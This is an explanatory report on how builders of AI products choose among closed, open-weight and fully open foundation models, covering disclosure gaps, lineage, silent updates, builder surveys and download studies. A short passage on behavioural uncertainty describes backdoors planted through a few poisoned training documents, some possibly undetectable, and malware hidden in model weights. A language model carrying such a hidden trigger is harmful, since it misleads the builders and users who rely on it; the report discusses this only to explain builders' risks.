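# How Downstream Builders Accept, Reject or Retrain Opaque Foundation Models

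## What a builder knows and does not know about a model

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that other people adapt or use for many purposes. Many firms that sell AI products build them on a model trained and released by another organisation, the developer, such as OpenAI, Alibaba or Meta. The product may be a chatbot, a coding tool or a further model. Firms and people who build this way are downstream builders. They usually do so because most of them cannot pay for the computing power needed to train a large model from scratch.

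Software firms have always used components written by strangers, and a programmer who doubts an open-source component can read its code, rebuild the program and compare the result with the distributed copy. Nobody can do this with a model. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, attribute the difference to the weights, the numerical values that training produces and that make up most of a model, because particular weights cannot be clearly linked to particular behaviour. A builder therefore has to take a good deal about a model on trust, and how much depends on what the developer releases.

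### What the developer hands over

Customers can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, only as a service. The builder's program sends text to the computers of the developer or a cloud company and receives text back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines such a model by the hidden procedure that turns the input into the output, which may include several language models, filters, a web search and a system prompt (the supplier's instructions, placed before the customer's own). The customer buys these parts together and cannot separate them.

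With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 or DeepSeek V4, the builder downloads the weights and can run or alter them on its own machines. The developer usually keeps the training data and training code. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) corrects the common description of these models as "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, asks AI developers for detailed information about their data, though not necessarily the data itself. In August 2026 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases for its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none supplied this information.

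A fully open model gives a builder the weights, data and code. A current example is Apertus 1.5, from the Swiss universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) list every training dataset and publish checkpoints, copies of the weights saved partway through training. They also concede that fully open models are increasingly rare and less capable than open-weight ones.

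Builders often alter the models they receive. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, such as a firm's own support tickets. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Most developers publish a model card, a short document on a model's training, uses, test results and limits. The large laboratories also publish longer safety reports, or system cards. OpenAI's for GPT-5 runs to forty pages and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 to more than two hundred. Builders cannot count on getting either kind of document. According to *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4, and Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 came late.

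### Five unknowns

| Unknown | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model | What the builder can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | What the developer chooses to tell | Often the size, rarely the sources | The data itself, too large to read | Search the data, if public |
| Lineage | The developer's word | The developer's or uploader's word | Documented stages, perhaps with closed teachers | Very little |
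| Behaviour on untested inputs | Tests describe the service on that day | Tests describe the copy in use | As for open-weight models | A lot, never everything |
| Security of the files | No weights to download | Altered weights, malicious code | The same, with more code open to review | Detect tampering, but not every hidden flaw |
| What the supplier does later | May change or withdraw the model | Cannot touch a downloaded copy | Cannot touch a downloaded copy | Keep a copy, if there is one to keep |

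Training data is among the topics developers disclose least about. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on a hundred items of disclosure, and the average was about 40. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30, so developers that release a model's weights may still disclose little about what went into them. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined only pretraining, the long first stage of training. It scored 27 open-weight releases out of 24 points, and they averaged 5.19. Most gave the size of the data, but none met the standard for describing its mix of subject areas. Another fourteen releases, classed as more open, averaged 16.07, though part of that gap is built in because the paper sorted models by access to data and code. A builder who upgrades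 to a newer model may also end up knowing less about its data. In 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same family, the score fell eleven times and rose six. The report on the first Llama named its data sources and their proportions, while the one on Llama 3.1 had no equivalent list.

Publishing the training data helps a builder only to a limited extent. The builder can search it for a given text, for example to see whether it contains the questions of a well-known test. But Zingg and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm that the published weights came from the published data. Training involves chance, so a second run on the same data yields different weights, and hardly anyone could afford a second run anyway.

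A model's provenance covers who trained it, on what data, and from which earlier models. Its lineage is the chain of earlier models back to the first base model, where a base model is an existing model that someone trained further to make a newer one. BgGPT, a Bulgarian model, is Google's Gemma 2 with further training, so anyone who builds on BgGPT also lacks whatever information Google didn't disclose about Gemma 2. The British firm Locai Labs releases all the data it used to make its Jupiter model, but it started from an NVIDIA model whose pretraining data is only partly public. Distillation makes lineage harder to trace, because a model can pick up traits from its teacher model, which is often closed. Even Apertus learned in one stage from text that other models had written. An AI bill of materials, a structured list of the models, datasets and software behind a product, could include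 all this information, but only to the extent that each supplier in the chain has recorded it and is willing to disclose it.

A builder also faces behavioural uncertainty, which means not knowing how a model will act on untested inputs or after the supplier changes it. Even full openness does not remove this uncertainty. Language models produce text that was not in their training data, so harmless data does not guarantee harmless answers. Someone may also have planted a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. A few poisoned documents in the training data can be enough to create one, and Zingg and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that an attacker can make some backdoors undetectable even to someone who has the weights. The weights do give the builder a fixed model to test. With a closed model, as Michaelov and colleagues note, a tester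 cannot tell whether a bad answer came from the language model, the hidden system prompt or a filter, and the system may be different next month.

File security mostly concerns builders who download models. An attacker can alter a popular model and upload it again under a convincing name, or hide malicious code in the scripts that load it. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) describes a technique for hiding malware inside the weights. A builder can check for tampering without help and with little effort by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and comparing it with the hash of the developer's original. A match rules out tampering in transit, but not a backdoor in the original. The software around a model can also be vulnerable. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) mapped 13,486 packages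 for working with language models and found 180 known vulnerabilities. A single library, transformers, affects more than 1,300 other packages. Customers of closed models are exposed too, because many of these packages connect a model to a company's own documents and systems, wherever the model runs.

Finally, a builder does not know how the supplier may later change the model or when it may retire it. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, read the terms and documentation of five model providers and found that they offer between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In the two cases where Facchini could compare a provider's policy with the notice it actually gave, the notice was shorter than the policy stated. A model can also change without being retired. Facchini had GPT-4.1 decide how much to invest in start-ups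 whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the exercise a year later under the same dated model name. Founders from elite universities got more money both times, but their advantage fell from about €17,000 to about €13,000. Undated names are tied even less closely to a single version. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that the name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Seven of the nine providers they examined published safety figures, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the figures came from the model they were using.

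Developers cannot change or withdraw weights that a builder has downloaded, but they also have no established channel for sending repairs to copies already in use. Only builders who run the model themselves are protected from changes and withdrawal. Those who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company are in much the same position as customers of a closed model. Of seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed quantization, the rounding of weights to save memory, which can affect the model's answers.

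### Three grounds for relying on a model anyway

A builder who cannot fully inspect a model can still have reasons to use it. These reasons come from disclosed information, the builder's own checks, and recourse if things go wrong.

A firm may have a long safety report on a model without clear permission to check it. Cohere, a Canadian developer, earned the highest percentage in Abraham and Bucknall's scoring of disclosure, but its terms forbid customers to use the service for benchmarking. Five others of the nine providers have clauses against competing uses that could also cover outside testing.

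Unlike the other two, recourse does not require the builder to understand the model. It can be a warranty, insurance or an indemnity, which is a supplier's contractual promise to cover a customer's losses from specified legal claims. It pays only after the harm, and only for harms specified in advance. It also requires someone to claim against. Apertus 1.5 is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, whose standard text disclaims warranties, so a builder who can see most of the model still has little claim on anyone if it fails. Even a builder with a good contract may struggle to prove fault. Zingg and colleagues observe that a developer whose model turns out to contain a backdoor can answer that someone else poisoned the data before it was collected.

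A builder can use a model without trusting it. *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 71 people at ten organisations that make or use language models. It defines trust as a positive expectation of someone or something, held by a person who stands to lose if it proves wrong. Reliance is conduct, so a firm can rely on a model it distrusts because a clerk reads every answer before it goes out, or because the alternatives are worse. Whether trust is deserved depends on the model and its developer, not on how the builder feels. The paper lists cues by which developers invite trust, including research papers, published principles and signed contracts, but a careless developer can produce all of these. A download or a purchase is therefore evidence of reliance, weak evidence of trust, and almost no evidence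 that the trust is warranted.

### An example: a model for customer support

Suppose an online furniture shop wants an assistant to answer questions about deliveries and refunds. It is considering a closed model, Qwen 3 on its own servers, and Apertus 1.5. The engineers Jiang and colleagues interviewed made this kind of choice in four stages. They decided whether reusing a model made sense, selected candidates, evaluated them on their own task, and deployed one.

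During selection, the shop will ask what data each model was trained on and which earlier models it was derived from. For the closed model and Qwen, only the developer can answer, and it may decline. For Apertus, the shop can look up the datasets if someone on staff has time. The shop's own engineer can check in minutes whether a downloaded file is genuine by using a hash.

The shop probably cares most about whether the assistant will promise refunds that the shop does not give. No system card covers this, because the developer has never seen the refund policy. The shop has to test for it itself, for instance by running a few hundred old customer queries through each candidate model and reading the answers.

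If the shop runs Qwen or Apertus itself, it can largely decide whether the assistant will still behave the same way next spring. The supplier of the closed model can only partly say whether it will. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, providers retire hosted versions within twelve to eighteen months of general release, and a newer model may respond to the same instructions more strictly or refuse more often. The shop would have to budget for testing its instructions again each time. It should also have a way to detect when a model disappears. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that some failures after a retirement were silent because the program caught the error and passed it on as if the model had written it. A customer asking the shop about a sofa would get an error message as the answer.

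The shop's lawyers will have to work out who pays for a wrong answer. They will look for an indemnity in the closed model's contract, and will probably find nobody upstream to claim against for the other two. The shop might still sensibly pick the closed model, since it may have no one to run a server and a mistaken refund on a bookcase costs little to put right. A hospital that got the same answers to the same questions would have reason to choose differently.

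## What builders say decides their choice of model

The furniture shop is invented, but several research teams have asked real builders how they choose a model. The answers vary with the kind of builder. People who download open-weight models talk about size, documentation and licences. Teams that build on closed models say they try the strongest ones on their own task and keep whichever works best. Companies that buy a finished product with a model inside it talk a lot about the supplier. Builders in all three groups rarely give the origin of the training data as their deciding reason.

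### Who answered the main survey

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and 95 people who use such models in their own software. Many of the publishers are also builders, since they further train somebody else's model.

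The researchers found publishers through the records of all 505,277 active language models on Hugging Face. They found users by searching GitHub, which turned up 169,314 applications that load a model from Hugging Face. They could write only to people with a public email address, which left 5,981 publishers and 20,787 users. In April and May 2026 they first invited a random sample, then people who had been active in the previous six months. Of those invited, 95 of 1,838 users (about 5%) and 50 of 697 publishers (about 7%) replied.

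Nearly half the invitations went unopened, so these rates overstate how many people read the request and declined. Even so, the survey's sample is small and lopsided. The researchers had planned the random round for a 5% margin of error, but only 31 of its 646 users answered. The other 64 respondents came from the round aimed at recently active people. Anyone who works in a company's private code or keeps their address private had almost no chance of being invited. Ajibode and colleagues accept that their findings may not apply to companies working with closed models.

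### What they look for in a model

Respondents rated ten kinds of information on a scale from "not important" to "critical". The table gives the share who chose "critical".

| Information | Users | Publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 40.3% | 51.2% |
| Documentation | 37.5% | 47.5% |
| Licence | 34.7% | 48.8% |
| Benchmark or leaderboard results | 26.4% | 22.0% |
| Disclosure of the base model | 25.0% | 48.8% |
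| Example code | 22.2% | 9.8% |
| Label saying what task the model is for | 19.4% | 31.7% |
| Download or usage figures | 13.9% | 22.0% |
| Known organisation | 12.5% | 9.8% |
| "Likes" and similar signals | 8.3% | 2.4% |

Size probably comes first because it determines whether a model will run on the builder's machines. A builder with one expensive processor can't use a model that needs four, however good its model card is.

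The exact order deserves little weight. The users' percentages fit a base of about 72 people, so some of the 95 evidently skipped the question, and on that base size beat documentation by only two votes. Ajibode and colleagues also converted the full ratings into points and calculated each item's share of the total. If all ten items mattered equally, each would get 10%. Among users, the shares ranged from 7.8% for likes to 12.6% for documentation, so most users think most of these items matter somewhat.

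Publishers called disclosure of the base model critical almost twice as often as users did, a difference large enough to take seriously. Someone who trains a model further and republishes it takes on its faults and licence terms under their own name, while someone who only uses it in an application can often replace it.

The list did not include safety test results, training data or running costs, so the survey doesn't show where those would have ranked.

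### What worries them

A separate question asked for the three risks that concerned people most when they reuse a model.

| Risk | Users | Publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance below what was claimed | 42.1% | 32.0% |
| Incomplete or unclear documentation | 31.6% | 18.0% |
| Results that others cannot reproduce | 25.3% | 28.0% |
| Licence violations | 23.2% | 14.0% |
| Hidden biases in outputs | 20.0% | 32.0% |
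| Contaminated or otherwise faulty training data | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Security flaws in weights or code | 18.9% | 22.0% |
| Unexpectedly high computing costs | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| Dataset provenance | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Reliance on earlier models that nobody maintains | 9.5% | 22.0% |
| Undisclosed dependence on earlier models | 6.3% | 16.0% |

Users mostly fear that a model will not do what its publisher promised. One complained that "many models did not match the performance that the official docs claimed". Nine of the twelve engineers in interviews that Jiang and colleagues published in 2023 raised the same problem, and two had followed a publisher's instructions and used the same hardware without getting the published results. Ten of the twelve complained of missing details, while three brought up security or privacy. The order of complaints has changed little since then, even though the language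 models of that period were far weaker than today's.

Only 9.5% of users chose dataset provenance, partly because of how the options were worded. People who worried about training data could also pick the option on faulty data, which 20.0% chose, so at most 29.5% chose one or the other. Each user could pick only three options, so a user who left provenance out may still have cared where data came from. The low figure does show that other risks came first, and that order of priorities is what matters when a builder has only an afternoon to compare models.

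### What they check, and what they do when facts are missing

Only 14.7% of users inspected the weights or did some other manual audit to verify which base model they were getting. More relied on the tags and model card on the hosting site (40.0%), academic papers (34.7%) or the organisation's reputation (24.2%), while 11.6% checked nothing. A model card and a developer's own paper can contain the same mistake, so consulting both is a weaker check than it seems.

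Some 31.4% of users and 27.9% of publishers had managed to trace a model's lineage further back than its immediate parent, and about one in seven used a tool to do it. Users who traced lineage wanted to comply with licences and other legal terms, to spot biased data, or to judge whether the model was reliable. The main obstacles were undocumented base models (mentioned by 45.3% of users) and information scattered across several sites (42.1%). Ajibode and colleagues conclude that tracing is rare because information is missing, and that people would do it if they could. This is doubtful as a full explanation, because people seldom work hard to find out about something that doesn't worry them, and undisclosed dependence on earlier models came last among users' worries in the study's own table of risks, at 6.3%.

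When facts are missing, users first search the project's GitHub page, its papers and discussion forums, and sometimes ask a chatbot. Then they run small tests. If they are still unsure, they often switch to another model, since Hugging Face has plenty. "If the uncertainty remains, I avoid using the model for production-like reuse," one user wrote, adding that such a model might still serve as a baseline for experiments. By their own account, then, users reject models because of missing information, but this doesn't seem to trouble them much. Of the users who answered a question about how hard it is to select a model, 40% called it easy and only 8.6% called it hard.

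Some of the information that seems to be missing is just in a different place from where builders look. Ajibode and colleagues asked publishers where they would put twenty kinds of information and users where they would expect to find them, and the two groups differed significantly on sixteen. For instance, most publishers describe their training settings in a general introductory file, while the largest share of users look for them in a configuration file. A builder who doesn't find the settings there may reject a model that does document them.

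Users want a compulsory template for model cards and a rule that publishers must declare parent models and training dependencies. They are less enthusiastic about the AI bill of materials. A fifth expected resistance to tools that generate one automatically, and one user objected that such tools produce "hallucinated or incomplete data" because they don't have access to the model's internals. For now, users rely on searching and testing instead of asking publishers for missing information, so a publisher may never learn why it lost a user.

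### Why publishers leave things out

Publishers mainly blame incomplete documentation on a lack of time. Only 22.0% said they fully document more than four fifths of their models. Of the roughly 39 who answered a question about obstacles, 64.1% (about 25) said time pressure always or often got in the way, and 38.5% said the same of the technical difficulty of recording everything. Far fewer cited secrecy, with 12.8% (about five) pointing to competitive concerns, 12.8% to proprietary datasets and 10.3% to proprietary details of the base model. Some publishers (28.2%) said there was often or always little demand for detailed documentation, which is plausible if dissatisfied users leave without complaining.

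There are good reasons to doubt that this holds for frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models. Most of the publishers in the survey release between one and five models a year, and the researchers reached them through public addresses on GitHub. Someone who adapts Llama in their spare time may have no secrets worth keeping and no colleague to write the model card. But if a company publishes a safety report of more than two hundred pages with little in it about training data, lack of time or staff is a poor explanation. Similarly, Meta published a list of data sources for the first Llama but not for Llama 3.1, even though the later project was much larger. Frontier laboratories also have more reason for secrecy, because a rival could learn far more from their training recipes than from a hobbyist's.

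Deadlines probably play some part in documentation problems at large companies, and they may explain why Google published its Gemini 2.5 model card late. Better templates and automatic record-keeping would help publishers who are short of time, but not companies that have decided to withhold documents permanently.

There is little direct testimony about motives inside developers. The closest is in *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), the full version of the interview study whose definition of trust appeared earlier. One interviewee said some staff wanted to be open about the model, both internally and with customers, while other teams resisted to protect trade secrets. Two more suggested that the need to protect such secrets and win customers' trust could lead a supplier to give misleading signs of trustworthiness. The suppliers in the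 study sell services built on language models and are not frontier laboratories, so this evidence is only suggestive. Survey respondents also have a reason to cite lack of time rather than admit to secrecy.

### Popularity, reputation and the supplier

Builders contradict one another, and sometimes themselves, about whether a model's popularity matters. Almost all of the twelve engineers interviewed by Jiang and colleagues said that popularity helped them choose. One saw it as a sign that the community trusted a model, and another said that popular models were usually well maintained. The engineers commonly took models from companies such as Google and Meta, whose data they believed to be carefully cleaned. In the 2026 survey, by contrast, the three items that users least often called critical were downloads, likes and a known organisation.

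Part of the gap comes from the method. An interviewee can call popularity useful without thinking it critical, and the engineers were among the most prolific contributors to Hugging Face. But in the later survey, 24.2% of users relied on an organisation's reputation to verify a base model, while 12.5% called a known organisation critical when choosing one. People may use reputation more than they like to admit, or so automatically that they don't think of it as a criterion. Download records are a better test of this than what people say about their own motives.

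Reputation matters much more when a company buys a model as a service than when it downloads one. The full study by Balayn and colleagues covers twelve organisations. Two thirds of those that buy language-model services expressed distrust of the models, and the buyers in banking, insurance and pharmaceuticals asked about privacy and wrong answers. Several people nonetheless described how confidence in a supplier had replaced any judgement of its model. An engineer at a buying company said that adopting a supplier's language models would not have felt comfortable without a long relationship with that supplier. Five product managers were reassured to know that another company already trusted or used such a service. One buyer wondered whether this was wise, saying, "Maybe it should be a 'trust but verify' situation."

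A supplier may have sold dependable accounting software for ten years. That record is some evidence that it will respond when something breaks, but much weaker evidence about a language model it probably got from someone else. The interviewers counted more than five organisations and at least twenty people in a typical supply chain, too many for any buyer to assess individually.

Information about the model sometimes mattered. A consultant at one supplier said a technical white paper had helped win over a customer, and that being unable to explain the model would have badly hurt the sale. A content designer reported that managers were steering staff from the image generator Midjourney towards Adobe's Firefly because the images Adobe had trained it on made Firefly easier to defend if anyone asked questions. This is a clear case of training data affecting a choice, though it is one person's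 account.

The sample leans towards sellers. Of the 71 interviewees, 48 worked for two suppliers of language models, and only 19 worked for companies that buy them. Three of the five authors are affiliated with ServiceNow, a business-software company, and recruitment started from their professional network. Much of the study's evidence about customers therefore comes from people whose job is to sell to them. The study still helps explain why companies rely on models they distrust. In the preliminary version, Balayn and colleagues described buyers who may take a service to keep up with competitors, even though they know the model isn't yet trustworthy. Buyers' demands also depend on who will see the answers. They chiefly asked for accuracy in tools that only employees use, but also worried about offensive answers when outsiders would use the tool.

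*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of ten security practitioners from eight companies on 15 September 2025. The participants found it hard to choose outside models they could trust. Their teams often relied on agreements with the supplier and on internal checks. Before making a final decision, they also considered where the data would be stored, whether the arrangement met the applicable rules, and whether the lawyers approved. To protect their own data, they mostly used isolated systems, legal reviews and terms that forbid the supplier to keep the data they send.

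Most of this concerns what happens to the customer's data, and very little concerns what the developer put into the model. A contract can settle where a bank's records are stored, but it can't show whether the model has a backdoor. The participants discussed recording the sources of training data and fingerprints of model files, but as something the field ought to develop. Ten people are too few to represent an industry, and the summary gives no count of how many companies did what. It does suggest that in a large company, the engineer who likes a model may not make the final decision.

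### Teams that build on closed models

Seventeen of the twenty teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* used closed models. Ten teams named Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's models, which were the strongest available when the interviews took place, between April and November 2025. All the teams had built agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps using other software. One team's agents prepared requests for medical insurance approval, and another's helped engineers sort out system failures.

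These teams said they tried the most capable models they could get and chose among them by their results on the team's own task. Price hardly affected the choice, because the model cost so little compared with the doctors and senior engineers whose time it saved. Of the three teams with open models, some had so much work that a closed service would have been too expensive, and others had to obey rules against sharing sensitive data. One team with a high volume of work retrained a model for maintaining infrastructure and ran it on processors the company already owned. The reasons Pan and colleagues report for choosing a model do not include its training data, its lineage or its developer's safety report.

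The testing is often informal. In an accompanying survey of 86 systems in use or on trial, 74% relied mainly on people to judge the results. Three quarters of teams compared versions in use or asked experts instead of using formal benchmarks. These methods may suit a builder who knows the task well. They will catch a model that keeps getting insurance forms wrong, but will probably miss one that misbehaves once in fifty thousand requests.

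Testing can also tie a team to the model it has tested. Some teams kept an old model running beside its replacement because their instructions and checks were written around the old model's behavior and stopped working with the new one. Such a team may keep a model for reasons unrelated to why it originally chose it.

Pan and colleagues chose to study successful systems and began with contacts in their own professional network. A company that considered every closed model and rejected them all would not be in the sample. The study is good evidence of how teams choose among models once they have decided to use one, but it provides almost no evidence about outright refusals.

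### What executive surveys measure

Surveys of managers have far more respondents, but most don't measure what decides a builder's choice of model. *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), by the consultancy McKinsey, covers about 500 organisations. Its respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment. McKinsey scored their answers on its own four-level scale of "maturity" in responsible AI, and the average rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year. Inaccuracy was a highly relevant risk for 74% of respondents and cybersecurity for 72%. Nearly two thirds named security and risk as the top barrier to using agents more widely.

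McKinsey also found that organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI scored higher and reported larger gains from AI. McKinsey, which sells advice on such programmes, concluded that the spending is "a key enabler" of value. But a large, profitable company can afford both the spending and the AI, so the figures don't show whether the spending caused the gains.

ISACA, a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people who work in auditing, security, privacy and related jobs. According to its *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 20% did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. Only 18% said that their organisation requires disclosure of AI use and enforces the rule. This last figure concerns employees who use AI to produce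 their work, not developers' disclosure of how they trained a model. ISACA also sells credentials in AI security and AI risk, which it promotes in its press release on the poll, *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026).

SAS, which sells data-analysis and AI software, commissioned a survey of 2,700 "decision-makers" in 28 countries. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that nearly 90% said agents play some part in decisions at their organisation, but only 66% said they trust agentic AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them work where agents help make decisions but do not trust them. Balayn and colleagues found the same reliance without trust in their interviews.

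None of these figures explains why a company turned down a particular model. Trust in AI is an attitude to a whole technology, whereas choosing a model means comparing products. A manager's general distrust of AI is no reason to prefer Claude to Qwen. Researchers can also ask too broadly about adoption. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about the organisation, its maturity in using AI, its current practices and future opportunities. It would be more useful here to ask which model the company last ruled out, and what it had learned about that model just before.

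General distrust can still lead a company to keep AI away from customers, delay a project, or have an employee approve each action, all without changing its model. Among ISACA's respondents, 36% said people sign off on most AI-generated actions.

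## What downloads and replacements show about their choices

People do not always choose as they say they do. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, users ranked documentation and licences highly and rarely said they worried about where training data came from. Download counts and the histories of software projects help check such answers because they record what builders did.

A download doesn't show whether anyone used the model, or even whether a person asked for it. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a small, old model called OPT-125M for its own tests (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025, *Economies of Open Intelligence*). Closed models don't appear in download counts.

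### An experiment with model cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether documentation affects people's choice of model by writing detailed model cards for 42 models on Hugging Face in November 2022. The models were among the 5,000 most downloaded, had been created in 2021 or 2022, and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote the new cards, which averaged about 600 words. Twenty-six went up in the week of 7 November and sixteen the following week. The researchers then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. As controls, they randomly chose 92 other models that met the same conditions and left their cards unchanged.

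Some models get far more downloads than others, so the researchers divided each model's weekly downloads by its own average before the change. Every model therefore starts at 1, and a value of 1.10 means a rise of 10%. They analysed the results with a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among the controls from the change among the treated models:

Y = β₀ + β₁·T + β₂·P + β₃·(T × P)

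Y is a model's normalised downloads. T is 1 for models that got a new card and 0 for controls. P is 1 for the weeks after the change and 0 for the weeks before. The four combinations of T and P give the following results.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a new card | β₀ + β₁ | β₀ + β₁ + β₂ + β₃ | β₂ + β₃ |
| Controls | β₀ | β₀ + β₂ | β₂ |
| Difference between the changes | | | β₃ |

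β₂ captures whatever happened to all the models, such as a busy month on the site. β₃ is the effect of the card, provided that the two groups would otherwise have moved in step.

In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for the models with new cards and by 2.4% for the controls. So β₂ is 0.024 and β₃ is 0.022 − 0.024 = −0.002, which is close to zero. In the second batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%). Downloads of the controls did not change significantly (p = 0.30), but the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.01). If downloads of the controls had stayed level, β₃ would be 0.29.

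This is weak evidence that cards attract downloads, mainly because the two batches disagree. The same person wrote both sets of cards, a week apart, and one set had no visible effect. Averaged over all 42 models, downloads rose by about 12%. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have reduced the first batch's downloads. But the holiday fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the controls' downloads rose slightly in the first batch's period, so there is little sign of a slump. Sixteen models is also a very small sample, and Liang and colleagues do not say that they chose at random which models got a card.

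Even if the 29% is right, it doesn't show which part of the card people responded to. A card mixes instructions for using a model with facts about its safety. When the same team analysed 32,111 existing cards, it found a section on training in 74.3% of them and a section on limitations in only 17.4%. Among the sections on how to use a model, 25.2% included practical help such as installation steps and sample code, and 8.1% included warnings against misuse. A builder may well download a model because its new card has sample code to copy, without reading the paragraph on bias. An experiment could separate these effects by giving some models cards with only instructions and others cards with only safety facts.

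### What popular models have in common

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, studied far more models, but only by observation. They started from the 2.67 million public models on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. They removed any less than 180 days old, smaller than 300 mebibytes or with fewer than two likes, which left 66,909. They then compared the top 10% by downloads over the previous 30 days with the bottom 80%, ignoring those in between, and repeated the comparison for likes.

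For each model they recorded 31 features, such as the length of its card, the number of code examples and whether it declared a licence. They used these features to train a classifier to tell popular models from unpopular ones. Given a random popular model and a random unpopular one, the classifier ranks the popular one higher about 86% of the time when popularity is measured by downloads and 85% when it is measured by likes. To see how much the classifier depends on a feature, they shuffled that feature's values among the models and measured how far this score fell. A fall of 0.035 means 3.5 percentage points.

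| Feature | Fall in score, downloads | Fall in score, likes |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the model card | 0.035 | 0.067 |
| Size of the model files | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Links to GitHub | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| Links to research papers | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| Code examples | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| Whether the model is quantized | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Whether a licence is declared | Not in the top ten | 0.015 |
| Whether a declared dataset is on Hugging Face | Not in the top ten | Not in the top ten |

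Card length ranked first on both measures. When popularity was measured by downloads, the median card length was 451 words for popular models and 234 for unpopular ones. Most of the differences are modest, though, and many unpopular models have long cards. A randomly chosen popular model has a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one about 65% of the time.

Declared datasets and licences distinguished popular models from unpopular ones much less clearly. The difference in each fell below the study's threshold for a small effect, which card length and code examples both passed. The team left two of its three dataset features out of the ranking because they overlapped too much with other features, and the third did not reach the top ten.

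That doesn't show that builders ignore licences, because the feature records only whether a publisher declared one. A free licence and one that forbids commercial use count the same. A company that rejects every model with a non-commercial licence would be acting on the concern that users described in the survey, but this measure would miss it. The dataset features have a similar weakness, since a dataset's name in a model's metadata may give a builder very little information about its contents.

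Popularity may also lead publishers to write longer cards. Wu and colleagues collected the cards and the download counts at the same time, so a publisher may have expanded a card after the model became popular. Someone whose model has thousands of users gets a lot of questions, and answering them in the card is easier than answering each person separately. A company's fame could also explain both the long card and the downloads, since a well-known company has staff to write the card and people may download its model because of the name.

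The researchers make no causal claim and say they did not control for a publisher's reputation beyond its broad type. When they trained the classifier on one type of publisher, such as companies, and tested it on another, such as universities, its score for downloads fell by an average of 17 percentage points. This suggests that some of what it had learned was specific to one type of publisher. The same caution applies to Liang and colleagues' finding that the 43% of models with a card in October 2022 accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

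Wu and colleagues also read the model cards of 18 popular models. Seventeen had code examples, and twelve discussed intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. They read no cards of unpopular models for comparison, and none of their 31 features measured safety content, so their results don't show whether safety content attracts users.

### Downloads of models with undisclosed training data

If missing information about training data deterred many builders, models without that information should struggle to gain users. Longpre and colleagues tracked 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day to reduce the effect of automated downloads. Because the site's records often lack details about models, they also paid trained annotators to examine 2,875 of the most downloaded ones, which made up about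 half of all downloads.

| Share of downloads going to models with | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Training data not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |
| No documented licence | 17.3% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 31.2% |

In 2025, for the first time, more downloads went to models with undisclosed data than to models whose data was available. This comparison uses shares of downloads, so it doesn't show how fast total downloads grew, but the number of models hosted on the site rose from about 75,000 in October 2022 to 2.67 million in February 2026.

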